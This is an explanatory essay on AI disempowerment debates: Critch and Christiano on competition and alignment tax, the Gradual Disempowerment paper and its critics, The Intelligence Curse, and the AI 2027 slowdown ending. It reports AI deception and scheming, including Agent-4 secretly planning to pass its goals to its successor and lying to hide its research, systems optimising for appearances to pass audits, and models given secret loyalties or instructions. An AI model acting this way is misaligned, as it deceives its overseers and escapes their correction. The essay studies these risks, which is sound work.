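Critch's basic worry was that companies aiming only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also pursue something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly, because looking after people takes so few resources.

The cost depends on what a company gives away. Suppose every company earns a 30 per cent return each year, and one reinvests all of it while the others pay part of it to their owners.

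| Share of the return paid out | Yearly growth | Growth over 20 years | Size compared with the full reinvestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 190-fold | 100% |
| 1% | 29.7% | 181-fold | 95% |
| 10% | 27% | 119-fold | 63% |
| 50% | 15% | 16-fold | 9% |

The last column is one growth factor divided by the other, compounded over the years, for example (1.297 ÷ 1.30)²⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the company that pays out 1 per cent starts with $100 billion, its owners receive $300 million in the first year and about $42 billion in the twentieth. They become much richer, and their company falls only about 5 per cent behind its most ruthless competitor.

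In a similar example, Christiano estimated that if everyone else saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by less than a third, so his estimate was somewhat cautious. He thought people would need only a small part of such an economy to be safe and live as well as they do today.

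Critch agreed that this cost is tiny in the long run, but thought it could be large at the start, when the outcome might be decided. Giving eight billion people $10,000 a year each would take $80 trillion, about 60 per cent of the $130 trillion that Shulman cited for the world economy. After the economy had grown 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30 per cent a year, the same payments would take 0.6 per cent of it. A country that fed everyone might fall behind one that didn't, and be conquered or bought before sharing became cheap.

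The effect of a small difference in size may also depend on the kind of competition, which the table does not show. A company with 95 per cent of its rival's wealth can usually keep trading, but being 5 per cent smaller might be fatal in a war, or in a market where the biggest company takes nearly everything. Christiano listed war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways for competition to do harm, and he thought that anyone worried about them should discuss the treaties that would prevent them. He also said that the differences between Critch's retellings have little to do with how likely such wars are.

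The table assumes that paying people is the only cost of keeping them. Supervision could cost far more. If waiting for human approval cuts a company's return from 30 to 20 per cent, after 20 years it has about a fifth of its rival's wealth, even if it never pays out a cent. This loss is an alignment tax, and Critch's boards face the same trade-off when they cancel their check-ins. But an AI that reliably wanted what its owners wanted would need little supervision, so the company could run at full speed and still pay them. For this reason, Christiano thought that work on single-single alignment was the easiest way to reduce the tax.

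When Christiano asked what advantage the ruthless companies would have at the start, Critch imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group forms that cares more about efficient business. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to hold talks about it. The group makes A more productive, so B feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Eventually the two groups matter more than the cultures they came from. In this version, the AI systems are aligned with the people in these groups, who don't mind whether humanity survives.

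Christiano asked why that group should get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest their money to gain influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to copy or invest in the group in A. Christiano agreed that such a group would have an advantage by then, but said this didn't explain how it got its lead, and Critch never gave an example that satisfied him.

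All of these calculations favour people who own something. A company perfectly aligned with its shareholders has no duty to anyone else, and the production web would have put most people out of work. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more money from savers to spenders than his argument requires. Countries might cut taxes to attract companies, as they cut regulation in version 1c, but he expected this even more slowly. People without shares would therefore depend for their survival on a government that could still tax the richest companies in the world.

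### Better machines or better institutions

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, is his own version of such a world. He had written it some months earlier, and noted that the two stories are similar in many ways. In both, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives can discuss their companies only with AI assistants telling them what to say. But in Christiano's story, people manage this economy rather well for a time. Governments sign treaties against the worst abuses, and can tell that these work, at least roughly, because nobody is dying. When Critch asked which of the machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, because each optimizes only for how things will look to people in hindsight. None of them aims to help people and fails because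 of what the other machines do. He assumed that about three years pass between a slightly strange world and runaway change, which he thought a little fast. He expected a slower transition to be much less dangerous because people would have time to find solutions.

One commenter saw this story as a test of a policy he called safety through constant vigilance, which means keeping somewhat misaligned systems in check with monitoring, good institutions and less competition. Critch's remedies depend on such a policy being possible. In Christiano's story, people try it, and it works for a while before failing completely, though a story can't prove that vigilance would fail in reality.

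Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch thought that trillion-dollar technology companies would always want their systems to obey them, and would pay for alignment research themselves. He therefore wanted most newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation, though he stressed that he wasn't asking Christiano to change fields.

Christiano replied that hardly anyone was working on alignment yet, so a few people could make a big difference, and that the field couldn't grow overnight when needed. He also doubted that the market would lead companies to do enough alignment work. He expected many customers to be content with systems like those in Critch's story, which seem to do a good job, keep the board happy and pass every audit that people can understand. If he is right, companies will pay for alignment only until they stop noticing problems. This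 is the low threshold for deployment that Critch described, and Christiano used it as a reason to do more alignment research.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for his newsletter, thought that each needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that a story would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed. Christiano had already told him that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also thought that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, but wouldn't remove other threats that AI poses to humanity's survival.

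For that last claim to hold, Christiano and Kosoy must assume that developers can stay competitive while making AI that still cares about its owners when nobody is checking. They must also assume that governments or the AI systems themselves will turn honest warnings into enforceable agreements before a less scrupulous rival wins. Critch must assume that companies will settle for less alignment than this and fail to agree on a higher standard. For his story to work even with fully aligned AI, he must make the stronger assumption that neglecting people brings an early advantage too large for later generosity to undo, and that nobody makes a deal to remove that advantage.

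## 2025 and 2026: the stories become a general argument

Critch never persuaded Christiano that companies with well-aligned AI would let their owners starve. In January 2025 six researchers returned to the problem with an argument that didn't depend on any particular story about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small, steady improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever sought power. The six included David Krueger, who had written *ARCHES* with Critch, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. The machine learning conference ICML accepted a version that year as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

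### Institutions that need people

The argument has six steps:

1. Institutions such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without human labour and thought.
3. Institutions that rely less on people become harder for people to influence in either way.
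4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If enough of them stop serving people, humans will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" if it does what the first step describes, a meaning close to what Critch called civilizational alignment. They think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep institutions aligned in this sense.

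The argument depends mostly on its second step. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He says Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because free, educated people with private property made those states richer and stronger. He thinks people have little direct control over their governments even now, and gives North Korea as the obvious example.

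Workers have bargaining power when a state depends on them for revenue. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. If half of them strike for a year, the government loses $40 billion and has to negotiate. After automation it collects $300 billion, but only $5 billion comes from workers, and the same strike costs it less than 1 per cent of its revenue.

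In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz endorsed the paper enthusiastically but doubted that taxes matter so much. He put more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work, since even a dictator has to keep enough people alive and willing to produce and fight. Mowshowitz expected AI to remove that need as well.

Governments do look after some people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A defender of the paper could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work it didn't need. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the effect of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. This is a fair explanation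 of why there is so little evidence, but it doesn't add any. History shows that useful people often gained rights, but not how quickly people would lose established rights, backed by courts and elections, once they stopped being useful.

### Economy, culture and state

The economic part of the argument begins with unemployment. Economists usually reply that people will always find some work, because even someone who is worse at everything can do what he is least bad at and leave the rest to others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth. If a person's work is worth $20 an hour, but waiting for him and correcting his mistakes costs the company $25 an hour, the company won't hire him even for free. Similarly, employers don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, which is also illegal. Duvenaud also expects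 investors to lose interest in universities, because money spent on educating people would earn less than money spent on machines.

He expects human surgeons to disappear even from a society that loves them, because a hospital that let a person operate when a machine was safer would be putting patients at risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which appeared two months after the paper, describes the same kind of loss as an "erosion of control", in which each step saves time or money and nobody decides to surrender authority.

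The most original part of the argument is about culture, and Duvenaud credits it to Kulveit. Customs and beliefs can spread without benefiting the people who hold them. In the past, a group with sufficiently harmful customs died out or copied its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. The pressure against harmful customs has weakened because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture. AI systems that make most of what people read and watch, and exchange ideas with each other, could move culture further from what is good for humans.

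Duvenaud's present-day example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know it is poor, but anyone who makes something longer and more useful loses viewers. Giving each maker a perfectly aligned AI wouldn't help, because each AI would advise its owner to keep making clickbait. This is the same bargaining failure as that of Critch's boards, in a case where almost nobody doubts that each party is served honestly. The harm is also fairly mild, and people have put up with it for years and can still watch something else.

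In politics, Duvenaud expects elected leaders to lean on AI advisers until they mostly pass on what the advisers recommend, which voters may at first experience as better government. Many people would live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. With no other way to get richer, they would spend their time demanding more for their own group. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks, no government could tolerate the freedom to protest that people have now, and a government that no longer needed workers would have less reason to let people move about freely. Wiblin pointed out that people would be losing power just when they had more leisure and better tools for political action than ever. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. He also conceded that groups would not have to compete over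 a fixed sum if people managed to win a larger total.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss in one domain undermines the remedies for losses in others, so the remedies fail together. Voters could pass laws to protect jobs, and public opinion could shame a government that ignored its voters. But a company that has replaced its staff has more money to lobby against such laws and to pay for films and articles that make them look backward. If a law fails, the company earns more and can spend more at the next election. By then, voters may also get most of their political information from AI supplied by the company or the government.

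How bad this gets depends on how strongly each domain affects the others. Suppose automation by itself costs people 10 points of influence out of 100 in each of the three, and every point lost in one domain causes a further loss of k points in each of the other two. The total loss in each domain, L, is then

L = 10 + 2kL, so L = 10 / (1 − 2k)

If k is 0.1, people lose 12.5 points and the spread between domains hardly matters. If k is 0.4, they lose 50. At 0.5 or above, each loss causes further losses until nothing is left. The paper makes a good case that k is greater than zero, but does not estimate it. This calculation also leaves out anything that would counteract the losses, such as growing public hostility to automation as people lose jobs.

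### Indicators and remedies

Because the process would have no dramatic beginning, Kulveit and colleagues want people to measure it.

| Domain | What they propose to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes; how much AI spends without supervision |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
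| State | How complex laws are, as a sign that people can't follow them without AI; the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces; whether voting still changes outcomes |

These indicators improve on Christiano's warning signs in one respect. Most of them measure who is doing something rather than how well it is going, so prosperity wouldn't hide them. But most would also rise if AI were serving people well. A country might let AI draft its laws because the drafts are clearer, and a lonely person might be better off with an AI companion than with nobody. The last indicator, whether voting still changes outcomes, is the closest to what matters and the hardest to measure. Duvenaud has since mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track lost influence over time. He also mentioned a proposal to train language models only on text written before some date, such as 1950,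 and test how well they predict what came next. If they did well, people could use similar models to predict where a policy would lead.

Mowshowitz asked what anyone would do about a bad reading. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI and giving the money to people, requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. Mowshowitz liked the tax but wondered how it would work once nearly all income came from AI in some way. An AI that can't legally hold assets could pay a human to hold them for it. Human overseers would be little use if they didn't understand the decisions and knew they would lose their jobs for slowing things down. He thought stopping the use of AI everywhere would take even more coordination than stopping its development, which people had not managed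 either. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

### If alignment were cheap

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, doubted that a failure of this kind was plausible if researchers solved single-single alignment without much extra cost. He pointed out that Kosoy and Christiano had made the same objection to Critch in 2021. He was more worried about power grabs, in which some people use AI to gain far more power than everyone else, and thought preventing those required quite different measures.

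Kulveit replied that companies, states and other organisations, rather than individuals, will develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations serve humans less well than they appear to. An AI perfectly aligned with a ministry helps the ministry grow, whether or not that benefits anyone outside it or even its minister. But a ministry can only give instructions through people, at least at first, so Kulveit needs to explain why those people would keep giving instructions that ruin them.

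Duvenaud answered that they may see the trap and still walk into it. He accepted that a really well-aligned AI would try to help its user avoid races that leave everyone worse off, and that this might be enough. He thought it depends on how much countries must give up to coordinate. If a country would lose 1 per cent of its growth by joining a treaty that slows automation, honest AI advisers will probably tell its leaders to join. If it would lose 30 per cent and its rivals may cheat, equally honest advisers may tell them to stay out. He later called aligned AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but cited the First World War as a case where many people saw the danger coming and partly made it worse by trying to prevent it.

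A second reason good advice might not be enough, Duvenaud told Wiblin, is that citizens may not get it. No government wants AI to help people organise a coup, and it may not want AI to help them organise a very effective protest. The state would then keep fully obedient systems for itself and allow everyone else only restricted ones. This is plausible, but it moves the argument towards Greenblatt's position, because somebody would then control the most powerful AI. Duvenaud thought the two dangers were hard to tell apart anyway when change is slow, since founding a company or a political party is also a bid for power.

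Another critic thought the feedback loops looked much weaker under three conditions. The first was that AI systems were aligned well enough for their makers to prevent blatant lying and tampering if they wanted to. The second was that no powerful society gave AI strong property rights before it was confident that AI shared human values. The third was that no country thought a war that might destroy humanity was a good idea. Owners would then know what their AI was doing and could replace it, and politicians could change systems that had obviously bad results. He admitted that the first condition might fail. He put the chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance that it would lie seriously without scheming at perhaps 10 per cent.

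One of the paper's authors mostly accepted the conditions but thought that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of them fully broke down. Companies do much harm without lying. AI systems might have no legal rights and still make most of the decisions, and he expected this condition to weaken first. Owners often don't know what their property is doing even now, and he admitted that this was true of his own shares. As in Critch's story, an executive who stops a harmful practice at his own company changes little if every competitor continues it.

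The critic then asked, much as Christiano had asked Critch, how the shareholders in the story lose their money. People who buy shares today know little about the companies, yet they usually get their dividends. He argued that even in a society that had gone badly wrong, a politician could surely win an election by asking why everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He could imagine a story in which dictators, shareholders or corrupt officials ended up with all the power, but he couldn't construct one in which AI systems spread through space with values no human endorsed while the remaining humans slowly starved. He asked the authors for such a story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible.

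Another participant tried to fill the gap by arguing that an AI needs no legal rights if a willing human lends it a bank account. He or she added that knowing about a danger doesn't always lead people to act on it, as with climate change and the AI companies' own warnings. The critic answered that if coordination were that hard, he would expect the world to be less prosperous than it is.

### What happens to the owners

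Duvenaud has acknowledged the same gap. He told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small income from the machine economy forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He offered historical comparisons instead. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But in both cases the wealth and power passed to other humans with their own aims. An aristocrat would have done much better if a loyal steward had founded the cotton mills on his behalf.

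His account of how comfortable people could later lose everything turns on scarcity. For a long time they might live in luxury while the machine economy grew around them. Eventually machines and people would compete for something that can't grow as fast, such as land or energy. Suppose a household's income rises by 5 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 20 per cent and rents rise with it. If rent takes a tenth of the household's income at first, it takes all of it when

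0.10 × 1.20ᵗ = 1.05ᵗ

which happens after about 17 years. The household's income has more than doubled by then, so it can buy far more of everything else, but it has nowhere to live. If it had instead kept a constant share of the machine economy by reinvesting most of its returns, its income would have risen by 20 per cent a year too, and rent would still take a tenth.

Households that own their land don't pay rent, but Duvenaud fears that a change in morals could lead them to lose it through law or politics rather than the market. The rest of society might come to see it as "criminally decadent" for a few dozen people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings, who might have a better claim to it. Whether these households lose their land depends on who controls the government. If AI still obeyed its owners, the owners could refuse to pass such a law.

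### Mowshowitz, Cowen and the monkeys

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, they have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at practically everything. He thinks people lose the second phase by default, even if everyone has an extremely capable AI that obeys only its user.

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also thought that many people would own AI, since they could already copy powerful models cheaply, and that American and Chinese systems were unlikely to conspire against humans. He expected lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't involve a conspiracy. He said that no committee of humans had ever been in charge,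 but that human choices had shaped events because nothing else could, and that institutions that failed people badly enough eventually had to change. He argued that checks and balances among AI systems would protect the systems from each other but wouldn't help bystanders.

To make Cowen's mistake clear, he added a seventh assumption that the paper leaves unstated: people will increasingly let AI act without human control, because those who insist on approving its decisions lose to those who don't. They will give an AI a goal, money and freedom to act, and then leave it alone.

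This explains why people would stop making decisions, but not why they would stop benefiting from them. If the AI's goal is what its owner really wants, it will look after the owner while it competes. Christiano calculated in 2021 that this may take only a small part of its returns. Mowshowitz imagines systems with blunt goals, such as making as much money as possible. Many companies might be willing to buy such a system, but if it pursued its goal until its owner starved, it would not be intent-aligned.

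Duvenaud has compared people in an AI economy to monkeys in a human one. Monkeys can't understand contracts or offer much that humans want to buy, and humans have taken over most of their land without any ill will. Mowshowitz uses the same comparison against Cowen, arguing that humans have checks and balances among themselves, but monkeys survive because many humans happen to want them to. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that harm requires hostility. It fits solved alignment much less well, because nobody designed humans to serve monkeys. A monkey that owned a tenth of the stock market and employed a brilliant and loyal human lawyer would be far better off than any real monkey. It would still depend on other people's willingness to enforce its claims, a weakness Duvenaud also identifies.

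He thinks something faster, such as a coup, will most likely interrupt the slow process. By then people would have gradually lost their connection to the state, perhaps to the point where much of the army consists of machines. The author who debated the three conditions likewise said that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking it makes an AI takeover more likely.

### Whether it would be a loss

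Some readers accepted the forecast but denied that the outcome would be bad. They argued that if AI systems can have experiences and lead good lives, a flourishing civilisation of them might be worth more than a human one, and that preferring humans might be prejudice in favour of their own species.

Duvenaud answered that people don't have to settle this to want to stay in charge. If living humans keep control, they can decide later to make room for other beings, and it would be surprising if the best possible future required everybody alive today to die or suffer. The outcome of competition, however, doesn't depend on anyone's approval. He expects competition to favour "locust-like" beings that grow for the sake of growing and have no use for art or children's laughter, though he admits that they might turn out to be admirable. Mowshowitz accepts that a planned handover could in principle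 go well, but he has yet to see a proposal that he thinks has much chance of avoiding human extinction, and he considers an accidental handover even less promising.

This reply works against anyone who expects a valuable future to appear by itself. It is weaker against someone who thinks AI systems will inherit decent values from the people who trained them, which is more likely the better alignment goes. Even then, the people pushed aside would still lose out, without having been consulted.

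### The numbers people give

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. The paper cites Critch's estimate of 50 per cent for extinction through industrial dehumanization. The participant who tried to answer the critic's question about shareholders gave about 40 per cent to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. He thought a direct takeover by scheming AI much less likely, at about 10 per cent after precautions. These figures cover different outcomes, and two of them include outcomes in which some humans rule. None is an estimate of how likely people are to lose control if alignment fully succeeds.

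"Gradual" may also mislead readers about speed. Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper, thought the process could take 5 to 10 years. The researcher known as Davidad expected irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, but extinction only after 10 to 20 years, because robots are hard to build. Mowshowitz found that plausible and thought people might already have passed the point of no return.

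### Later models and criticism

Other researchers have since tried to make the argument more exact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces it to a chain of steps in which generally capable AI spreads, displaces human labour, and leaves people without autonomy and eventually unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this process as unintentional and as involving many agents. Because people welcome the spread of AI for its benefits, the paper places much of the protection at the later steps, in how society absorbs AI and whether people's needs continue to be met. If tax-funded payments or dividends replaced wages, people could still afford what they need, though they might still have no say.

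*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have now from whether they can get it back. One quantity, H, runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for a great deal. Another, Q, is low when the estimated chance of permanent loss is high. A country under military occupation might have a low H and a fairly high Q, because occupations end. A rich country whose people can still overrule the AI that runs their courts, army and power stations, but are forgetting how to run them without it, might have a high H and a low Q. The gradual stories are warnings about the second country, which an index of present influence alone would rank as the safer of the two. The paper acknowledges that setting a value for H requires a moral judgement about which kinds of influence count, and that a single number doesn't show how influence is divided among people.

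*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that machines will compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, suggests that people who work with AI will first compete with people who don't. For example, a newspaper columnist might let an AI draft her articles and change little. She could publish three times as much as her rivals, but the articles would reflect her own views less and less. If editors preferred the faster columnist, public debate would start to drift away from what people think, even though every article still carried a human name. This could begin well before AI can do anyone's whole job, and an indicator that counts only the content AI makes on its own would miss it.

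*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the most basic criticism, which is that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress while everything else in society changes. The premise matters because bargaining power doesn't fall in step with the number of jobs. If AI did 80 per cent of all work and nobody could replace the people who did the rest, those people could still bring the economy to a halt. A society that was losing jobs quickly might also interrupt progress by rioting, by electing governments that tax or ban AI, or by becoming too poor to buy what the machines make. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance as something that weakens as AI spreads, but it is uncertain whether it would weaken before it interrupted progress.

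### Two versions in which some humans keep power

The writer L Rudolf L (Rudolf Laine) approached the same premise as a story. His *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) runs from the first AI agents to an economy of robots. AI improves steadily, without a sudden explosion of intelligence, and its makers keep it largely under control. Companies that automate beat those that don't, office work disappears first, and robots take over manual work during the 2030s. The story predicts that programmers and office workers will lose their jobs well before builders and nurses do. People can check this prediction, but the order of job losses alone would not show whether they were also losing political power.

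Laine and Luke Drago made the economic argument explicitly in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025. They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little reason to educate its people or listen to them, and oil-rich countries often end up badly governed, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the same incentives for governments and companies everywhere. They predict that companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace employees one level at a time up to the top. The earliest sign would therefore be a fall in entry-level hiring, followed by falling investment in education and a state budget that depends on AI profits instead of wages.

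Drago and Laine point out that the curse isn't inevitable. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions and technology that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. They later founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to let people create and own digital copies of their expertise. A worker could earn money from such a copy as long as it added something that a general AI lacked.

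*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman get free schools and health care, but have very little say in how their rulers govern. These two countries may be the more relevant examples for anyone worried about disempowerment, because they show that a state can provide for people without answering to them.

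The comparison also addresses the critic's question about what happens to the shareholders. In an oil state somebody collects the revenue, and *The Intelligence Curse* assumes that somebody will collect it from AI too. In its account, the few who own or govern the machines no longer need most people, who lose power as a result. This can happen without a drifting culture, a misaligned company or an AI with its own goals, and it works best if the machines are perfectly obedient. But it means giving up the claim that humanity as a whole loses control, since the owners keep theirs.

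## April 2025: the AI 2027 ending in which alignment works

If machines do almost all the work and obey whoever commands them, it matters a great deal who commands them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts ten to twenty American executives and officials in command. As Alexander had expected in *Ascended Economy?*, superintelligence arrives abruptly. It comes about a year after the first AI that can do a programmer's whole job.

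The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, does this research better than any human. But Agent-4 plans to give its successor Agent-4's goals instead of those in the Spec. Researchers collect circumstantial evidence of this, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. In response, the government sets up the Oversight Committee. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to an AI takeover. In the other, two members vote differently and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down.

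Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the takeover ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder overall, because they were trying to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. They call the slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation, and consider its assumptions about technical alignment optimistic. They endorse the vote to slow down, but there are many later choices they don't endorse. In this ending, things go well through luck, intense research and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Their recommendation came in 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

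The story's dates were closer to the course of events the group thought most likely than to its median estimates, which were somewhat later. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers was mid-2028, by which time superintelligence already exists in the story.

### A merged project and its committee

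After the vote, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had exchanged thoughts, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions tell contradictory lies, which show that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how models like itself think and was hiding the results, so OpenBrain shuts it down.

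The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. The researchers avoid training it to make this reasoning look good, since that could teach it to hide what it is thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would soon notice if it started plotting. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. This slowdown is a very large alignment tax, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

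OpenBrain can accept the tax because the government removes its American competitors. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, about five times what China's project has. Their leaders cooperate because they get a place in the merged project.

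Unlike the boards in Critch's story, OpenBrain has no American rival left to take advantage of its caution. But the merger that allows this caution also gives a single group control of the most powerful technology in the country.

The members soon realise how much power they will have. An aligned superintelligence will follow orders, but the Spec is vague about whose orders count and seems to give priority to the company's leaders. A few members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly alter the Spec so that the AI worked for them while appearing to obey everyone. If the Spec tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, possibly without breaking the law.

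Nobody tries it at this stage. Some members have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide.

The committee then sets its own rules. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee has to approve any change to the Spec. Its formal orders take priority over those of individual leaders, and the AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later models. The members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, except ordinary customers'.

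If the President asks the AI for a plan to force three executives off the committee, the three can read his request in the logs and organise against him. This makes it hard for members to use the AI against one another, but it does little for anyone outside the committee. If all the members agreed to keep power permanently, they could use the logs to check that nobody was backing out. The logs protect the public only if at least one member disagrees and is willing to warn Congress or the press.

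### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

| Model | Date | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Autumn 2027 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not fully, though Safer-2 can | Researchers find the evidence good enough to let it design its successor |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | The tests suggest so, but AI systems wrote most of them |

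Researchers use Safer-1 mainly to learn how training goes wrong. They try many training methods, read what each resulting model is thinking, and compare its goals with those in the Spec. After many failures, they find a method that rewards having the right goals instead of appearing to have them. The resulting model, Safer-2, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so in the story the huge alignment tax lasts only a few months.

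Safer-3 uses a more powerful design, similar to Agent-4's, and people can no longer read its reasoning directly. They rely on Safer-2, which they trust and which can read that reasoning, to check it for them. OpenBrain plans to continue this chain indefinitely, with each model overseeing the next. The plan depends on each model catching its successor's mistakes, and Critch had worried about small errors building up over such a series of generations.

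By April 2028 almost a million copies of Safer-4 are doing research at 40 times human speed. Safer-4 is far better than the best humans in every field, and the alignment researchers can't keep up. They disagree about whether it is aligned. If it isn't, they won't find out until it is too late. Some of them ask for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain carries on. The technical staff sit at their screens while the AI tutors them, but they fall further behind every day.

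Safer-4 does turn out to be aligned, but the people in the story have no way to be sure of this.

### Robots and a fair election

In February 2028 Safer-3 offers the President three strategies. America can keep its AI locked up and let China overtake it, build up its AI as fast as possible and try to win outright, or make a deal. He chooses the second. America and China both set up special economic zones, where AI can build a robot economy without the usual regulations. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain expects output of all kinds of robots to reach a million a month by mid-year.

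People still do much of the physical work at first. An AI watches each factory worker through a camera and explains exactly how to install every part, so the workers no longer decide how to do their jobs. The robots they build will be able to replace them. The armed forces get priority for the robots.

Most voters want AI development to stop. In March OpenBrain's net approval rating is about minus 20 per cent, and the Vice President is trailing badly in the presidential race. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some committee members want the government to use it to find out which policies people would like, while others object that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. Since everyone can see the logs, nobody can get its advice in secret.

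The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. Some members do this on principle, but there is also an unspoken threat that somebody will go to the press. If one candidate gets speeches from the AI, so does the other, and the President's opponents see any advice he gets on popular policies.

Equal access makes the contest fairer but not entirely neutral. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, which presumably helps the party that built it. The government also gets credit for a peace treaty that the AI negotiates. By September the Vice President is five points ahead, and in November he wins easily.

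When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AI, he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take over, but the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and most people accept this. Voters get a real choice between the two candidates, but the committee has decided how much help each one receives and could have decided differently.

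### The bargain of July 2028

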